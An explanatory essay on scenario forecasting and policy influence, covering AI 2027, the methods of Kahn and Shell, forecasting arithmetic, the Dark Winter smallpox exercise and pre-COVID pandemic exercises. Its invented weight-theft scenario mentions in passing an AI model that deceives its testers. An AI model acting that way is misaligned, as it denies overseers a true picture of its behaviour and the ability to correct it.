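# Scenario Forecasts of Advanced AI and Their Influence on Policy

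## What a scenario forecast is and how it differs from a probability estimate

A scenario forecast is a detailed, dated story of a future that its authors present as plausible or likely. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) use the form to describe how the technology might develop over the coming years, including the month in which a new capability arrives and how companies and governments respond. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is one example. Some authors mainly want to get the future roughly right, while others also want officials to read the story and act on it.

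A probability estimate gives a number or range for how likely an outcome is, without describing how it would come about. Surveys of AI researchers produce such estimates, as do prediction markets, where people bet on what will happen.

### One risk in three forms

One risk AI companies face is the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model. A probability estimate of this risk might be a 20% chance (an invented figure) that a foreign state steals the weights of a leading American model before the end of 2028.

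A scenario forecast, also invented, might go like this. In February 2028 a Chinese intelligence service bribes a contractor at the leading American lab, who copies the weights out in small pieces over nine days. The lab notices in March and tells the White House in April. By summer the Chinese competitor is two months behind instead of a year. The American lab drops its plan to pause and repair a model that deceives its testers. The plot of *AI 2027* depends on a theft of roughly this kind, as its co-author Eli Lifland recounts in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview.

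A tabletop exercise is a staged crisis in which participants play officials and make decisions as the organisers reveal events. For example, one participant might play the president and another the head of an AI lab. The organisers might then announce that the model's weights have turned up on servers abroad and give everyone forty minutes to respond. What happens next depends on what the participants choose. The nonprofit that wrote *AI 2027* offers its own exercise, according to AI Futures Project's *About Us*. An exercise provides evidence about how people decide under pressure, but very little about how likely the crisis is.

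People can score the number, since about one in five of the events to which a good forecaster gives 20% should happen. An official can also multiply it by the damage the event would do and compare the result with other dangers. But in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that a decision-maker can learn little from a bare 20% about whether a given course of action would shift the odds. The story suggests places to intervene, such as the vetting of contractors or the month that passed before the White House heard. The author made these details up, though, so they may not be the right places.

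Numerical forecasts are also less firm than they look. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, a gap of 69 years between two descriptions that sound similar.

### From nuclear war to oil

The scenario as a planning tool comes from Herman Kahn, a defence strategist at RAND in the 1950s, when the organisation worked largely on nuclear war. In a draft survey of RAND's methods, Kahn and a colleague distinguished "statistical uncertainty", which mathematics can handle, from "real uncertainty", which comes from clashing assumptions and objectives and which calculation cannot settle. *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017) dates the draft to 1957. Kahn used scenarios to address real uncertainty. Each scenario had to answer how a situation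 might come about, step by step, and what each actor could do at each step to prevent it, divert it or help it along.

According to *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (Millett, 2009), Kahn insisted that these stories were strictly hypothetical, not forecasts, and he had no use for probabilities in them.

Pierre Wack, a planner at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, took up the method around 1970. He cared less about the path than about the different worlds the company might face, and he presented these in sets. Wack (1985) recalls in *Scenarios* that Shell's top managers saw six scenarios in September 1972, grouped into two families. In the A family, an oil supply crisis arrived in 1975. In the B family, enough energy remained available, and the planners wrote those scenarios largely to show managers how much would have to go right for that to happen. The crisis came in the autumn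 of 1973, about two years earlier than in the A family.

Shell still publishes sets of scenarios. *The 2026 Energy Security Scenarios* (2026) has three, and the company warns investors that they are not "predictions of likely future events or outcomes". Yet Wack's own account shows how hard it is to keep judgments of likelihood out of scenarios, because his team had a forecast and only declined to put a number on it. He writes that the A family emerged as the most likely outcome, and that by 1973 his team regarded the disruption as certain, though they did not know how soon it would come, how far prices would rise or how the various players would react.

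Scenario planners have argued about that refusal ever since. Those who side with Wack say that a number makes a plausible story look like a prediction, so managers prepare for the most likely future and neglect the rest. Millett replies that managers never treat the stories equally. They favor the one that fits the company's habits, and having to state a probability exposes hidden assumptions. Millett sold a probability-based method, but his point about managers does not depend on that. Calling every scenario in a set equally likely is also a problem, because four detailed stories do not have a 25% chance each when nearly all possible futures lie outside the set.

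The British government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) also contains a set of five scenarios, meant to help policymakers test their assumptions. These are exploratory scenarios, which examine what could happen without recommending a course of action and usually come in sets. An advocacy scenario is written to win support for a course of action, by showing it succeed or showing things go badly without it. One scenario in Shell's current set comes close to this. It assumes that warming is limited to 1.5°C and works out how the world might get there, although Shell does not go as far as campaigning for it.

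An AI scenario forecast lays out a step-by-step path, as Kahn's scenarios did, but it adds dates and is presented as likely. Both Kahn and Wack disavowed any claim to likelihood for their scenarios. The arithmetic that follows matters because the AI forecast is presented as likely.

### The price of detail

Suppose that the story of the stolen weights has ten steps, each 90% likely and each independent of the others. A step here is any claim that could fail, such as the contractor taking the bribe. The chance that all ten happen is

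$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35.$$

With twenty such steps it is

$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.12.$$

A reader could reasonably find every sentence of the longer version plausible, even though the whole story has only about a one in eight chance of coming true as told.

The steps in a real scenario depend on one another, so we should multiply the probability of each step given that the earlier ones have happened. If the first step is 90% likely and each of the other nine is 97% likely once its predecessors have occurred, the ten-step scenario has a probability of about 68%. A scenario with closely connected steps can therefore be fairly likely as a whole, but adding a step can never make it more likely. For example, a theft in February through a bribed contractor can't be more likely than a theft of any kind.

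Wack applied this arithmetic at Shell, where he worked. In one of the B scenarios, which his team called "three miracles", oil stayed plentiful. The first miracle was geological. Shell's exploration staff gave a 30% chance of finding the necessary reserves in any one oil province, but only a very small chance of finding them in all the provinces at once. (With just three independent provinces, the chance would be under 3%.) The other two miracles were political goodwill among the producers and a complete absence of accidents. Managers had been treating this future as the normal one, but a scenario in which things carry on as before also depends on many steps.

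The main reason to write a detailed story anyway is that it can get some steps wrong and still be right about the overall course of events. In the earlier example of ten independent steps at 90% each, the chance that all ten happen is 35%, but the chance that at least eight happen is 93%. Whether eight is enough depends on which two fail. If the contractor refuses the bribe and the spies break into a server instead, everything after that can happen much as written. But if the American lab never had a lead worth stealing, the rest of the plot fails too.

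Lifland says that specific statements are less likely to be true than vague ones but give other people something to dispute and build on. On the most important points, the *AI 2027* team tried to write what it thought was most likely. Elsewhere it added details it knew were unlikely. For example, Lifland recalled giving the scenario's specific set of goals for the AI systems a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

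Lifland also points out that a story built from the likeliest outcome for each month will be too calm. If each month has a 3% chance of some wild event, an author who picks the likeliest outcome will leave it out every time. But the chance of getting through two years without one is 0.97 to the 24th power, or about 48%, so a future with at least one wild event is slightly more likely than a future with none. An author who wants a realistic story has to include an event that is unlikely by itself, and critics will then criticize the story for that event.

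Some evidence suggests that a scenario can get the general shape of events right. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, wrote a story that *Musings on Scenario Forecasting and AI* credits with anticipating chatbots and the practice of having models write out their reasoning in steps. But this is only one story, and a sympathetic reader picked out its correct predictions afterwards. "General shape" is also a vague phrase, and it means most when forecasters say in advance which claims belong to the shape and which are incidental detail.

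### The most likely year and the median year

A scenario forecast needs dates, so an author who believes that something could arrive in any of thirty years has to pick one. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* defines two common ways to summarize such a belief. The modal year is the most likely year for the event, and the median year is the year by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened.

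They coincide when the spread of dates is symmetrical. Beliefs about when a new technology will arrive are seldom symmetrical, because a milestone that hasn't been reached cannot arrive earlier than today but can arrive very late or never. Here is an invented forecast for an AI milestone, made at the end of 2026.

| Year of arrival | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 8% | 8% |
| 2028 | 14% | 22% |
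| 2029 | 10% | 32% |
| 2030 | 7% | 39% |
| 2031 | 5% | 44% |
| 2032 | 4% | 48% |
| 2033 | 3% | 51% |
| 2034–2040 | 17% | 68% |
| 2041–2060 | 17% | 85% |
| After 2060, or never | 15% | 100% |

The mode is 2028, the most likely single year. The median is 2033, the year in which the cumulative probability passes 50%. Someone with these beliefs could honestly set a scenario in 2028 while thinking it 78% likely that the milestone will not have arrived by the end of that year.

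Confusing a scenario's date with a median estimate produces false news reports. A journalist who compared the scenario's 2028 date with the 2033 median from a later interview would report a five-year delay, although the forecaster had not changed any probabilities. AI Futures Project complains that several newspapers made this comparison with its own dates. New evidence could also move the median later while leaving 2028 the most likely year, if it only raised the probability of much later dates.

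### Four levels of influence

People who say that a story "influenced policy" can be referring to any of four levels of influence, each of which needs its own evidence.

- Attention: officials met the story. A quotation in which an official names it will do, or a record of a briefing.
- Belief: they changed their minds. This takes a before and an after, such as a changed vote, and preferably the official's own account of the reason, since votes also change under party pressure.
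- Agenda: the story was a subject of debate. The debate record shows it, whether that is a hearing transcript or the minutes of a committee.
- Decision: policy changed. The best evidence is a document from inside the process, written at the time, that names the story as a reason for the change.

A scenario can have one level of influence without another. A legislator may read a scenario aloud to mock it, which puts it on the agenda without changing anyone's beliefs. An aide may draft a rule after reading a scenario that the minister never opened.

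Shell's experience shows how much more attention scenarios can get than influence over decisions. Wack gave long presentations to an appreciative audience of the company's second-tier managers, and the planners thought they had won over a large share of them. Within months they found that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios. According to *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history of the company's scenarios, the first batch also reached policymakers in Britain and the United States, to alert them to the threat from OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries. Wack concluded from the talks that governments would react only after the fact.

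Any energy policy that those governments adopted in 1974 came after both Shell's briefings and an oil embargo, and the embargo alone is enough to explain it. Some officials had also heard the warning by another route. *Ghost in a Shell* notes that the head of Shell told the British prime minister in 1971 that Middle Eastern reserves were declining. Fosbrook also questions whether the scenarios contributed directly to Shell's financial success, and traces much of the method's reputation to a business press with an interest in selling it.

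When a bill or an official's concern about AI follows a scenario, the timing is weak evidence that the scenario caused it, because there may be other causes. A leap in AI capabilities can prompt one person to write a scenario and another to draft a bill, with no contact between them. Officials who are already worried are the most likely to invite a scenario's author to meet them, so their concern may have led to the meeting rather than resulted from it.

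Suppose a government had a 60% chance of adopting a rule within the year without a widely read story, and a 65% chance with it. If the rule passed after the story came out, newspapers might well credit the story. But the story would have made the difference in only five of every 65 cases in which the rule passed, or one in thirteen.

A better way to judge whether a scenario influenced a rule is to ask what would have happened without the scenario, and to look for evidence that rival explanations would not account for. A draft of the rule from before the scenario was published is strong evidence against influence. Evidence for influence includes an unusual detail that appears in the scenario and then in the rule, but nowhere else, or a participant who credits the scenario despite having nothing to gain from doing so.

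## Dark Winter and the smallpox vaccination campaign

On 22 and 23 June 2001, twelve current and former American officials met at Andrews Air Force Base, outside Washington, for Dark Winter, a tabletop exercise about a smallpox attack on the United States. Less than eighteen months later, President George W. Bush announced a plan to vaccinate health workers across the country against smallpox, which no longer existed outside laboratories. *Dark Winter and the Spring of 1972* (Barrett, 2006) ranks the exercise among the most influential simulations of its kind and credits its briefings with winning support for a national vaccination campaign. But the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters came between the exercise and the plan, and by 2002 a war with Iraq looked likely.

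Smallpox killed about 30% of the people who caught it, and an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century. A worldwide vaccination effort wiped it out in the late 1970s. The United States had stopped routine vaccination in 1972, so by 2001 almost nobody under 30 had any protection, and older people's immunity had faded. Two laboratories, one American and one Russian, officially kept the virus. The Soviet Union had also secretly produced tons of it as a weapon, and nobody knew for certain where all of it had gone.

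### Three meetings in December

The idea for the exercise came from John Hamre, a former deputy secretary of defence who ran the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Tara O'Toole and Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins University's biodefence centre designed it with two colleagues from ANSER, a research institute. An Oklahoma City institute for the prevention of terrorism paid for it. These details come from the organisers' own account, *Dark Winter*, by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

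The players acted as the National Security Council, which advises the president in a crisis. Sam Nunn, a former chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, played the president. James Woolsey and William Sessions played the heads of the CIA and the FBI, jobs they had once held, and Governor Frank Keating of Oklahoma played himself. Lakoff writes in *Unprepared* that the organisers picked such people partly because serving officials would find them credible afterwards. The designers said they wanted to raise awareness among national security experts and "to catalyze actions" on prevention and response. That purpose makes Dark Winter close to an advocacy scenario, although it took the form of an exercise.

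*Dark Winter* (2001), the script from the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense, sets three council meetings over two weeks in December 2002. The players got their information from briefings, private memos, newspaper summaries and clips of mock television news. The first meeting was supposed to deal with Iraqi troops near Kuwait. Instead the players watched a local newscast from Oklahoma City, and Nunn told them that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had confirmed smallpox there. By the second meeting, television stations were repeatedly showing a mother holding a toddler and pleading for vaccine while police in riot gear pushed her back.

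| Date in the story | Cases | Deaths | Vaccine left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 December | 20 confirmed, 30 suspected, in 3 states | None reported | 12 million doses |
| 15 December | 2,000 in 15 states | 300 | 1.25 million doses |
| 22 December | 16,000 in 25 states | 1,000 | None |
| 6 February (projection) | 3 million | 1 million | First new doses due in late January |

The players had less control than the format suggests. O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby (2002) write in *Shining Light on "Dark Winter"* that players' decisions affected the outcome wherever possible. But Lakoff argues that no decision could have averted disaster, and the handling of the vaccine supports this. At the first meeting the players chose ring vaccination, which means finding and vaccinating the people around each patient. By Barrett's account, they expected this to use about a million doses. At the second meeting they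 learned that political pressure had since pushed nine million doses out to the states, so their attempt to conserve vaccine had achieved almost nothing.

### The assumed rate of spread

Three hidden assumptions drove the case counts. Barrett lists them as 3,000 people infected in the initial attack, ten new infections from each patient, and a death rate of 30%. The projection for February follows from three rounds of tenfold growth:

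$$3{,}000 \times 10^3 = 3{,}000{,}000.$$

Ten infections per patient was at the high end. If each patient infects three people instead, the same calculation gives 81,000, or 37 times fewer.

Scientific American's *Uncertain Threat* quotes J. Michael Lane, a former head of the CDC's smallpox eradication programme, as saying that a patient rarely infected more than two or three people. Patients could not pass on the virus until they had symptoms, and by then most felt too ill to get out of bed. CDC modellers Meltzer, Damon and colleagues (2001) similarly assumed three infections per patient in *Modeling Potential Responses to Smallpox as a Bioterrorist Weapon*. A later modelling paper, *Logistics of community smallpox control through contact tracing and ring vaccination*, treats two to five as plausible for historical smallpox.

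The fullest count of how many people each initial case infected came after the campaign had ended. *Transmission patterns of smallpox* (Bhatnagar, Stoto and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 51 outbreaks in Europe and North America after the Second World War. The median was two, and in about half the outbreaks the initial case infected one person or none, but the range was 0 to 38. Outbreaks that spread mainly inside hospitals had a median of 12, against one for those that stayed in the community. The median was one when doctors recognised the first case and five when they did not.

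A median also understates the danger, because a few large outbreaks account for much of the spread. Suppose the first patient infects two people in each of nine outbreaks and 38 in a tenth. The median is two, but the average is 5.6, and the average determines how fast an epidemic grows after an attack that infects thousands of people at once.

Ten infections per patient is a defensible figure for the first round of a surprise attack. The designers based it on the Yugoslav outbreak of 1972, in which a pilgrim returning from Mecca apparently infected 11 people. Lakoff says the designers examined 34 European outbreaks and chose this one because its rate would produce a cascading crisis, even though it was not the most likely rate. Barrett adds that most of the Yugoslav patients lived in Kosovo, a poor and neglected province where as many as 30% of people had never been vaccinated. Even there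 the virus spread erratically. None of the pilgrim's 37 fellow bus passengers caught it, nor did any of the 21 people in the household.

The tenfold rate is much harder to defend in later rounds, once doctors know they are dealing with smallpox. *Detecting Differential Transmissibilities That Affect the Size of Self-Limited Outbreaks*, a reanalysis of European outbreaks from 1958 to 1973, estimates that control measures cut transmission by 75% after the first imported cases. If we apply that reduction to Dark Winter, each of the 3,000 initial victims still infects ten people, but each later patient infects only 2.5. The final round then has 187,500 cases, which is still a catastrophe but about a sixteenth of the number the players saw.

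In their centre's account, the designers answer that victims in past European outbreaks could infect 10 to 20 others, and that smallpox has never struck a population as dense, mobile and unvaccinated as today's. They have a point about immunity, since most Europeans in the post-war outbreaks had received the vaccine as children. High transmission also has precedents, such as the engineer with a cough who infected 19 people in a German hospital in 1970, including one who had only stepped into the lobby by mistake. Barrett, however, cites an outbreak in a largely unvaccinated part of Nigeria where the virus spread slowly, mostly through close contact. The centre also now describes its model's inputs as fictional, which is hard to reconcile with a defence based on historical data. The players saw a still higher figure on one briefing slide, where a single case was said to have historically infected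 13 to 20 others, though the slide comments called the projections "highly speculative".

The finding that the country had too little vaccine holds up better than the death toll. The CDC modelling paper estimated that an attack infecting 100 people would require about nine million doses, assuming each patient infected three others and control measures began after a month. Dark Winter's attack infected thirty times as many people. The number of doses needed would not rise in strict proportion, because nobody needs vaccinating twice, but 12 million would clearly have fallen short. That conclusion depends heavily on the size of the attack, which the designers also had to invent.

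### The route to the White House

A month after the exercise, Nunn, Keating, Hamre and three other experts testified to a House subcommittee (U.S. House of Representatives, 2001). Nunn told the subcommittee that "our lack of preparation is a real emergency." According to Lakoff, a committee chairman who watched the exercise's video felt caught in the middle of a film. The chairman asked staff how the authorities had finally controlled the epidemic and learned that it had not been controlled.

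Few people heard about the exercise that summer, and most of those who did were not very alarmed, according to Pitt Med, the magazine of the University of Pittsburgh's medical school. After September 11, Vice President Dick Cheney watched the tapes and asked for a briefing. That October, Northern Nevada Business Weekly's *A growing consensus U.S. unprepared for bioterrorism* reported that Larsen, one of the two designers from ANSER, had taken a vial of inhalable powder into a White House meeting with Cheney, and that no security officer had asked about it. Tom Ridge, the new homeland security adviser, and leading members of Congress also had briefings. Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld referred to the exercise several times.

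The first anthrax letter reached a Florida media company about three weeks after September 11, and others went to news organisations and politicians. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Dark Winter of Biological Terrorism* describes how bioterrorism went from a subject for specialists to constant news. On 25 October, after anthrax had arrived in the Senate's own mail, a Senate subcommittee watched a presentation of Dark Winter and held a hearing on it. In the hearing record, Senate Armed Services Committee's *The Dark Winter Scenario and Bioterrorism* (2002), the subcommittee's chairman, Mary Landrieu, writes that she and its senior Republican had decided before September 11 to hold the hearing. Dark Winter had therefore reached the agenda of at least two congressional subcommittees before either attack.

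Evidence that Dark Winter changed beliefs is weaker. O'Toole recalls a deputy secretary of defence saying after the exercise that he had felt tentative for most of it because the subject was so unfamiliar. Cheney's request for a briefing shows interest, but he made it in the weeks after September 11, when he was probably already worried about a biological attack.

### The vaccine order

The strongest claim that Dark Winter influenced a government decision concerns the vaccine supply. Pitt Med reports that O'Toole and others briefed Cheney in September 2001, that the government ordered new vaccine within the week, and that the country later had 300 million doses, enough for everyone. If the timing is right, the order could not have been a response to the anthrax letters, which nobody knew about yet, but it could have been a response to September 11. The account also comes from an admiring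 profile of O'Toole in the magazine of a medical school that had just hired her.

The government was already buying smallpox vaccine before Dark Winter took place. One of the slides shown to Nunn and the other participants mentions a CDC contract for 40 million doses, with deliveries from 2004. In September 2000, nine months before the exercise, Democracy Now!'s *bio terrorism a phantom menace* reported that the CDC was having vaccine made because it had received a directive calling this a national priority. Dark Winter could still have made the order larger or faster.

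*How Did the Smallpox Vaccination Program Come About?* (Rose, 2006) puts the health department's spending on civilian biodefence at $271 million in 2001 and nearly $3 billion in 2002. Rose interviewed nearly twenty federal and local health officials and treats the anthrax attacks as the catalyst for this burst of activity. In June 2002 a new bioterrorism law added support for developing smallpox vaccines.

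### The vaccination campaign

Vaccinating people in advance carries a medical risk that stockpiling vaccine does not. The vaccine contains a live virus related to smallpox. At a White House briefing on 13 December 2002, the day Bush announced the plan, officials said to expect 14 to 52 life-threatening reactions per million people vaccinated, according to the transcript published by the U.S. Embassy (2002). They did not recommend the vaccine for the general public.

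The civilian plan had three stages. In the first, states would vaccinate about 500,000 health workers who volunteered, within 30 days, so that they could respond to an outbreak without catching smallpox. In the second, states would offer the vaccine to up to 10 million more health workers, police officers, firefighters and other emergency workers. In the third, members of the public who insisted on the vaccine could get it.

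Officials estimated that the first stage would cause between 7 and 26 life-threatening reactions. Whether that risk was justified depended on the chance of an attack. Suppose that vaccinating those workers beforehand would save 1,000 lives in an outbreak (an invented figure), and count each reaction as a death. At 26 reactions, the plan would save more lives than it took, on average, only if the chance of an attack exceeded 2.6%. The government never published such a probability. At a meeting in June 2002, the CDC's vaccine advisers complained that they had data on the vaccine's safety and effectiveness but none on the risk of the disease. Dark Winter could not provide that data because it was an exercise. D. A. Henderson, who had led the worldwide eradication of smallpox and founded the Hopkins centre, had called the likelihood of an attack small.

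The campaign went badly from the start. The CDC began shipping vaccine in late January 2003, and about a month later states had given only 7,000 doses. The federal government had no scheme to compensate people injured by the vaccine, and health workers' unions and professional associations had already voiced doubts. In March the CDC reported heart problems among people who had received the vaccine, including heart attacks and inflammation of the heart muscle. Officials pointed out that the heart attack patients had existing risk factors, but this did little to ease concern. In April a military reservist died after receiving both smallpox and anthrax vaccines. States began to suspend their programmes, and by the end of the year roughly 39,000 people had received the vaccine, which was about 8% of the first-stage target and close to the 40,000 emergency workers Lane had originally wanted to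 vaccinate.

CDC officials maintained that this was enough to mount a credible response, and that the planning had built skills useful in other emergencies. The Institute of Medicine, the National Academies body that reviewed the programme, was more guarded. According to Rose, it repeatedly stressed that such benefits depended on details, some of which were hard to discern.

### Iraq and other causes

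Worry about smallpox was well established among specialists by 2001. Lakoff describes a 1999 meeting of government biodefence experts who agreed unanimously that smallpox was the main biological threat to prepare for, because of how much damage it could do. *Smallpox* (O'Toole, 1999) describes a fictional city infected by a terrorist release during a vice-presidential visit. Federal scientists had also been studying the virus under a research programme that followed a 1999 Institute of Medicine report (LeDuc, Damon and colleagues, 2002, *Smallpox Research Activities*). Dark Winter was partly a product of this concern, so the exercise cannot have caused all of it.

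The plan's first two stages roughly matched advice that came out of the exercise. Nunn told Congress that emergency workers would need vaccination well before any attack, since nobody could expect them to expose themselves and their families to smallpox. But the CDC's advisers also raised this idea in recommendations published in June 2001. They judged the risk of a deliberate release to be low, and said that vaccinating medical and public health staff in advance might make sense if the risk rose.

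The timing also counts against a direct link. In November 2001, about two months after Cheney's briefing, a journalist asked the CDC's senior adviser on smallpox preparedness about vaccinating health and emergency workers, and the adviser said it was not part of the strategy. By early 2002 the administration had decided on some kind of programme. A CDC official told Rose that the decision came from the highest levels of government, before the health department formally asked the vaccine advisers to consider the question that February. According to the advisers' meeting record from June, there was no sign that the threat had grown since September 11, though the perception of risk had.

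Rose's interviewees consistently linked the administration's fear of smallpox to information that Iraq might have biological weapons and might use them in the coming war. This explains the campaign's timing better than Dark Winter does, and it also explains why the White House applied pressure when the CDC's own experts saw little new danger. But the interviewees were health officials describing other people's motives, and Rose found little in the public record about what the cabinet discussed.

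Dark Winter may have strengthened the association with Iraq. In its script, Iraq imports equipment that could make biological weapons, and an Iraqi defector later blames Baghdad for the attack, a claim the briefing memo calls "highly credible". Barrett criticises the organisers for this and notes that the suspicion of Iraq later proved false. But no account shows that Cheney or anyone else came to suspect Iraq because of the exercise, and the administration had its own intelligence reports, though they were mistaken.

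The people behind the exercise also had other ways to press their case; Henderson, for example, became an adviser to the health secretary. The government would very probably still have bought more vaccine after September 11 without Dark Winter, though perhaps not as much or as quickly. It is hard to see why the White House would have gone against its own health agency's inclination and pushed to vaccinate half a million people if there had been no prospect of war with Iraq.

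## Pandemic exercises held before COVID-19

The September 11 attacks came less than three months after Dark Winter, so it is hard to say how much the exercise would have achieved without them. Four later exercises were not followed by such an attack. Britain ran Exercise Cygnus in 2016, and the American exercises Clade X, Crimson Contagion and Event 201 followed in 2018 and 2019. Each rehearsed a severe pandemic, and COVID-19 then showed how little governments had done about the findings, though only Cygnus had left officials much time to act.

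| Exercise | Disease in the story | Toll in the story | Players | Time until the first known COVID-19 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cygnus, October 2016 | Influenza | 200,000–400,000 extra British deaths | Serving ministers and officials | 38 months |
| Clade X, May 2018 | New parainfluenza virus | About 10% of infected people die | Former officials, one serving congresswoman | 19 months |
| Crimson Contagion, August 2019 | H7N9 bird flu | 586,000 American deaths | Serving officials | 4 months |
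| Event 201, October 2019 | New coronavirus | 65 million deaths worldwide | Mostly business and foundation leaders, a few serving officials | 10 weeks |

### Cygnus and its 22 lessons

The Cygnus scenario began in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that would affect up to half the British population. Vaccine had been ordered but had not arrived. More than 950 people from government departments, the health service, local emergency groups and six prisons took part over three days, mostly from their usual workplaces by email and telephone. Ministers attended mock meetings of COBR, the centre from which the government manages emergencies, and the health secretary chaired one.

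The official report, Public Health England's *Annex B* (2020), dates from July 2017, but the government did not publish it until 2020. Its main conclusion was that Britain's plans and capability were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". The national strategy, written in 2011, referred to plans or organisations that no longer existed or needed updating. Some local bodies relied on staff memories of the 2009 swine flu pandemic. Hospitals intended to free beds by moving patients into social care, but local officials doubted that social care could take them. Participants also discussed mass burials and the rationing of treatment with little thought for how the public would react.

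The best evidence on what happened next comes from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, which could compel officials to hand over documents from the time. Its *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) describes a meeting of a National Security Council subcommittee in February 2017, where Prime Minister Theresa May called pandemic influenza the greatest risk the country faced. The members agreed that the government should consider encouraging people in non-essential jobs to stay at home, plan for pandemics with different characteristics, and look at more radical ways to slow transmission. They did not mention the exercise's main conclusion.

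A new Pandemic Flu Readiness Board took on the work the following month, with a plan that left out all three ideas. The subcommittee never met again. The board did not meet for a year from November 2018, and its next meeting was on 23 January 2020.

By then officials had drafted an emergency bill and done some of the work on managing large numbers of deaths, but they had not finished planning for extra capacity in hospitals and social care. An internal progress table from June 2020 listed 14 of the 22 lessons as incomplete. *Annex A*, the health department's public account, says that actions on all 22 recommendations "have been taken forward". Both statements can be true, because an action that has been taken forward may still be incomplete.

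Cygnus therefore received plenty of attention, had a place on the agenda, and led to at least one clear decision, the creation of the board. Although the exercise had found the country unprepared, it may have helped persuade the responsible minister that the problem was in hand. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the Inquiry that he learned about Cygnus and the board and "found that reassuring".

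### The American exercises

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which had helped to design Dark Winter, ran the Clade X exercise on 15 May 2018. The story began with clusters of illness in Frankfurt and Caracas, according to Pandora Report's *Clade X Discussion Panel* (2019), and the players had to work through ten major policy problems. As in Dark Winter, mainly former high-ranking officials played the president's advisers (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2018). The centre afterwards called for measures including a stronger public health system, a national plan for using all the country's healthcare resources in a catastrophe, and an international strategy on research that increases the risk of pandemics.

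Serving politicians mostly encountered Clade X through later versions. In January 2019, three members of Congress and two senior administration officials played in a rerun, according to CSIS's *Clade X Pandemic Simulation Exercise* (2019). NTI, a security nonprofit, took an adapted version to Capitol Hill. These later versions are good evidence that politicians paid attention to the exercise, but there is little sign that anyone carried out its recommendations before 2020. The government's own exercise in the summer of 2019 revealed several of the same weaknesses.

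The US Department of Health and Human Services ran the Crimson Contagion exercise in 2019. Its *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) lists 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 87 hospitals and the White House National Security Council among the participants. In the scenario, tourists fall ill in China and carry a new influenza virus home by air, and the first American case appears in Chicago. Participants entered the scenario 47 days later, when forecasts already showed 110 million Americans falling ill.

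Most of the findings concerned law, money and factories. HHS was supposed to lead the response, but it could not assign tasks to other departments or pay them for their help. FEMA, the disaster agency, can do both after a hurricane, but the law governing its disaster fund does not clearly cover a pandemic. HHS would need more than $10 billion immediately to secure vaccines and other supplies. The country lacked the factories or raw materials for almost all of them, including masks, needles and syringes. During the exercise, HHS and FEMA each sent briefings to the White House, which caused confusion about whose were official.

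A draft report on the exercise existed by October 2019. The New York Times obtained it the following spring, and its story, reprinted by Pulse Uganda as *Before Virus Outbreak, a Cascade of Warnings Went Unheeded*, describes federal agencies jockeying over who was in charge. According to HuffPost, the newspaper found that the Trump administration took little action on many of the lessons. Judging the exercise by that inaction is rather harsh, because no department could have built a mask industry between August and December, though settling who was in charge would have taken less time. The problem was also not new. HHS had designed the whole series because earlier outbreaks had shown that the country was poorly prepared for emergencies that FEMA does not lead.

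Event 201 was a much smaller exercise, lasting three and a half hours in a New York hotel on 18 October 2019. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Event 201* lists 15 players, including executives from Marriott, Lufthansa and the delivery company UPS. The players also included George Gao, the head of China's Center for Disease Control and Prevention, and a deputy director of its American counterpart. In the scenario, a coronavirus passes from bats to pigs to people, starting on Brazilian farms, and cases double every week. The organisers made seven recommendations, including larger vaccine stockpiles, more manufacturing capacity and plans for businesses to help governments. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2020) issued them on 17 January 2020, too late for anyone to carry them out before the pandemic began.

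### No shock and no owner

Two explanations for the weak follow-through are that no disaster made the work urgent and that nobody had the job of doing it.

British officials had a probability estimate as well as a scenario. A briefing note by a senior health department official put the chance of an influenza pandemic at 3% in any year, with 750,000 deaths in a reasonable worst case. Even if only a fraction of pandemics were that bad, the average loss would justify a lot of preparation. But at 3% a year, the chance of no pandemic in three years is 0.97 cubed, or about 91%, so a minister who put off preparing for that long would very probably face no consequences.

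In January 2019 the Cabinet Office's emergencies unit paused all but a few essential tasks to prepare for a no-deal Brexit, which, unlike a pandemic, had a firm date. Ministers later told the Inquiry that this work had helped, partly because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff it could redeploy. Hallett accepts some of the benefits but concludes that the Cygnus work would have missed its 2018 deadline anyway. The unit's director had warned in August 2017 that the programme had too few resources.

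The best evidence that shocks matter comes from MERS, a deadly disease caused by a coronavirus. South Korea had a real outbreak in 2015 and quarantined about 17,000 people. It then built up isolation beds and a network of public and private laboratories, which helped it find and isolate COVID-19 cases quickly in 2020. Britain had only Exercise Alice, a rehearsal in February 2016 in which three MERS cases grew to 50. Participants asked how South Korea had handled its outbreak, and they listed 12 actions, including a briefing paper on that outbreak and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation. The health department finished neither. The two countries differ in other ways, which weakens the comparison, but the outbreak and the exercise involved the same disease and were less than a year apart.

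A real outbreak can also make governments complacent. Swine flu was mild for most people in 2009, and Hallett thinks it gave British governments a false sense of security.

Alice also supports the explanation about responsibility, because the health department was supposed to allocate the 12 actions and never did. Cygnus is harder to explain this way, because the work stalled even though it had a board with two chairs, a work plan and two ministers to report to. Nobody outside government could complain, because the report was not public. The Local Government Association, which represents the councils that run much of social care, obtained it only after another body took legal action in 2020.

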